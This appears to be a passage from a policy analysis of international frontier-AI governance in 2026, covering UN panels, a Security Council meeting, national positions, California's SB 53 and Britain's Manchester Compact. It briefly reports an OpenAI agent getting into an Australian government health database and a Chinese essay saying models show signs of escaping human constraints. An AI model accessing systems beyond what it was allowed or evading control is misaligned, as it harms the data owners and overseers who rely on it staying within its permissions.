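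The US government gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce, which was named in the 2025 edition, did not respond when a journalist asked for one. Officials had commented on the text, so they may have objected to something in it. Or they may have been leaving another international project, as they left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The second explanation seems more likely, because the report recommends no policy and the US government voted against the UN Panel in February, the month the report came out.

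The US government no longer had a nominee among the advisers. The practical loss was limited, because American researchers still helped to write the report and American companies reviewed it. But the US government has more influence over frontier developers than any other government, and without a nominee it is freer to ignore the findings.

### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

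Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarise what the five permanent members said:

| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| France | Capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to control the risks; states should make common rules within the UN |
| Britain | Governments must ensure that AI is safe, that companies are transparent and that countries are prepared for incidents |
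| China | Countries should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause |
| Russia | People must keep control of AI, but each state should decide on the controls for itself |

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States and said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. A binding Council decision would therefore require the United States to drop its objection to global rules and Russia to accept controls that other states had helped to set.

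The invited speakers asked for more than most governments offered. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested building systems that states could use to verify compliance.

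BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Leading companies may benefit from standards that suit them, so their support does not prove that the standards are good, but it does weaken the claim that international rules would be unworkable for the industry.

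### Where the main powers stood at the end of 2026

Trump's statements that autumn sounded inconsistent. On 22 September he told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Days later he agreed to the incident channel with China. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

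These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects to binding commitments. He has accepted a bilateral channel and voluntary tests, which the United States can abandon at any time, and has rejected arrangements that would let other countries constrain American companies. The United States is therefore more likely to agree to a narrow deal on incidents than to a global regulator.

China presents itself as the more cooperative power. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. The think tank Brookings describes China's work on a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. China also voted for the UN Panel, and its representative asked at the vote that building capacity in poorer countries be a core issue. China could gain some influence from this approach because it negotiates at the UN alongside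 a large bloc of developing countries.

China's economic planning agency also announced on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk that such an authoritative Chinese outlet had used.

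An essay in a Party journal shows which views officials are now allowed to express, but it does not require developers to do anything. Better evidence of a change in policy would be a law requiring Chinese companies to test their models for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights.

Britain has the most detailed proposal. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered his country as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact and said Britain would seek agreement on it during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The announcement, Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four "guardrails":

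- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from bad actors.

The second and third guardrails are the easiest to turn into law, because a regulator can tell whether a company reported an incident or let an inspector in. The first describes a result that nobody can yet guarantee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute had just told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and lack reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. A state that agreed to the first guardrail would need to know what evidence would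 show compliance. The institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no testers of their own. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting avoids creating British rules that later clash with a global standard, but it makes domestic law depend on governments that may never agree. Krasodomski writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the plan needs both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block or weaken the text.

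### What the panels changed

California is the clearest example of an expert group's advice leading to a law. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. Its final report, published in June 2025, favoured more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party assessment.

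Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, revised a new one, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law follows the report's advice on disclosure more fully than its advice on outside assessment, because it does not require independent audits.

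There is good evidence that the experts influenced SB 53. The governor who had rejected SB 1047 commissioned their advice, the sponsor changed SB 53 because of it, and the law matches much of what they recommended. But they were not necessarily the only cause. Many companies had already published frameworks after Seoul, which made a duty to publish them easier to meet, and SB 53 placed lighter requirements on developers than SB 1047 would have.

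The Safety Report contributed to this only indirectly. The California group cited the 2025 edition, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the group's lead writers, later helped write the 2026 edition. But unlike the two international panels, the group was allowed to recommend policy, and it reported to someone who could sign a law.

For other decisions the link is weaker:

| Decision | Known link to an expert panel | Other likely causes |
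|---|---|---|
| Creation of the UN Panel and Global Dialogue | The UN's AI Advisory Body recommended both | Developing countries had long wanted a say in governing AI |
| California's SB 53 | The governor's expert group shaped the bill | Companies already published frameworks |
| Singapore Consensus | Its writers call it a complement to the Safety Report | Several people worked on both |
| Security Council meeting | Bengio spoke, two days after the UN Panel's brief | The Hugging Face breach was already public |
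| US–China incident channel | None stated in the announcement | Recent incidents and wider talks between the two powers |
| Manchester Compact | None stated in the announcement | Advice from the AI Security Institute and talks with company heads |

The first row shows a limited success for expert advice. Member states accepted the recommendation to create a panel and a forum within a year. Setting up institutions is easier than restraining companies because few governments lose anything by it.

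Burnham's announcement mentioned neither panel. He based his warning on the AI Security Institute and on conversations with the heads of AI companies, and pointed to a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that he suspected AI tools had helped to carry out. The panels may still have influenced him, since staff of the same institute run much of the Safety Report's secretariat and know its evidence well. But a government with its own testers needs a panel less, and can get newer information than any published report contains.

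In New Delhi, Teo mentioned a Singaporean law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone reports them. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report cannot have prompted this law, because Singapore had passed it the year before, though the law does fit the report's findings on fake pornography.

Incidents seem to have influenced governments more than reports did. The 2026 Safety Report appeared in February, and the United States responded by staying away. After the Hugging Face breach, the Security Council met on the subject, and the United States and China agreed to talk about incidents. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that September's General Assembly debate, up from five statements four years earlier. Much of that rise would have happened without any panel, because AI had become far more capable and more widely used. The panels' most likely contribution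 was to give officials an explanation of the breach when they suddenly needed one, but this is hard to trace in a final text.

Bengio proposed in New Delhi that the Safety Report include a set of policy options and the likely consequences of each, which would make the evidence easier to use while leaving the choice to governments. But he opposes recommendations by the UN Panel. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reported him saying in July that they would "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence. The two positions are compatible if the Safety Report doesn't favor any option, though the people who select the options and estimate their consequences would still influence the decision.

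### Which reasons governments have acted on

Governments have done most where a country benefits from cooperating even if others contribute little:

| Reason to coordinate | What governments have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harms cross borders | US–China incident channel | A common definition of an incident and a duty to report across borders |
| Tests and data are shared goods | Joint exercises and free testing tools | Guaranteed access to companies' models and records |
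| Many states cannot test what they use | UN Panel, Global Dialogue and Britain's offer of expertise | Money and trained staff in those countries |
| Competition lowers safety | Voluntary company frameworks and some regional laws | Minimum standards that rival powers share, and a way to verify them |
| Open-weight models spread everywhere | Agreement among experts on research priorities | Common conditions for releasing weights |

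The arguments for a binding agreement are strongest in the last two rows, where governments have done least. On competition, each government has a reason to wait. Trump accepts guardrails only if they do not help China, and Britain wants an agreement before it legislates. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to let the other check its developers. In New Delhi, Bengio called for ways to verify compliance with international agreements, but there is not yet an agreement on frontier models to verify.

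Governments may be making a later agreement on open-weight models harder to reach. The Singapore Consensus calls managing the misuse of these models a shared international interest. Yet many states want capable models of their own, partly so that no foreign government can cut them off. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models. If governments follow this advice, an agreement on when to release weights will have to cover more developers in 2030 than it would today.
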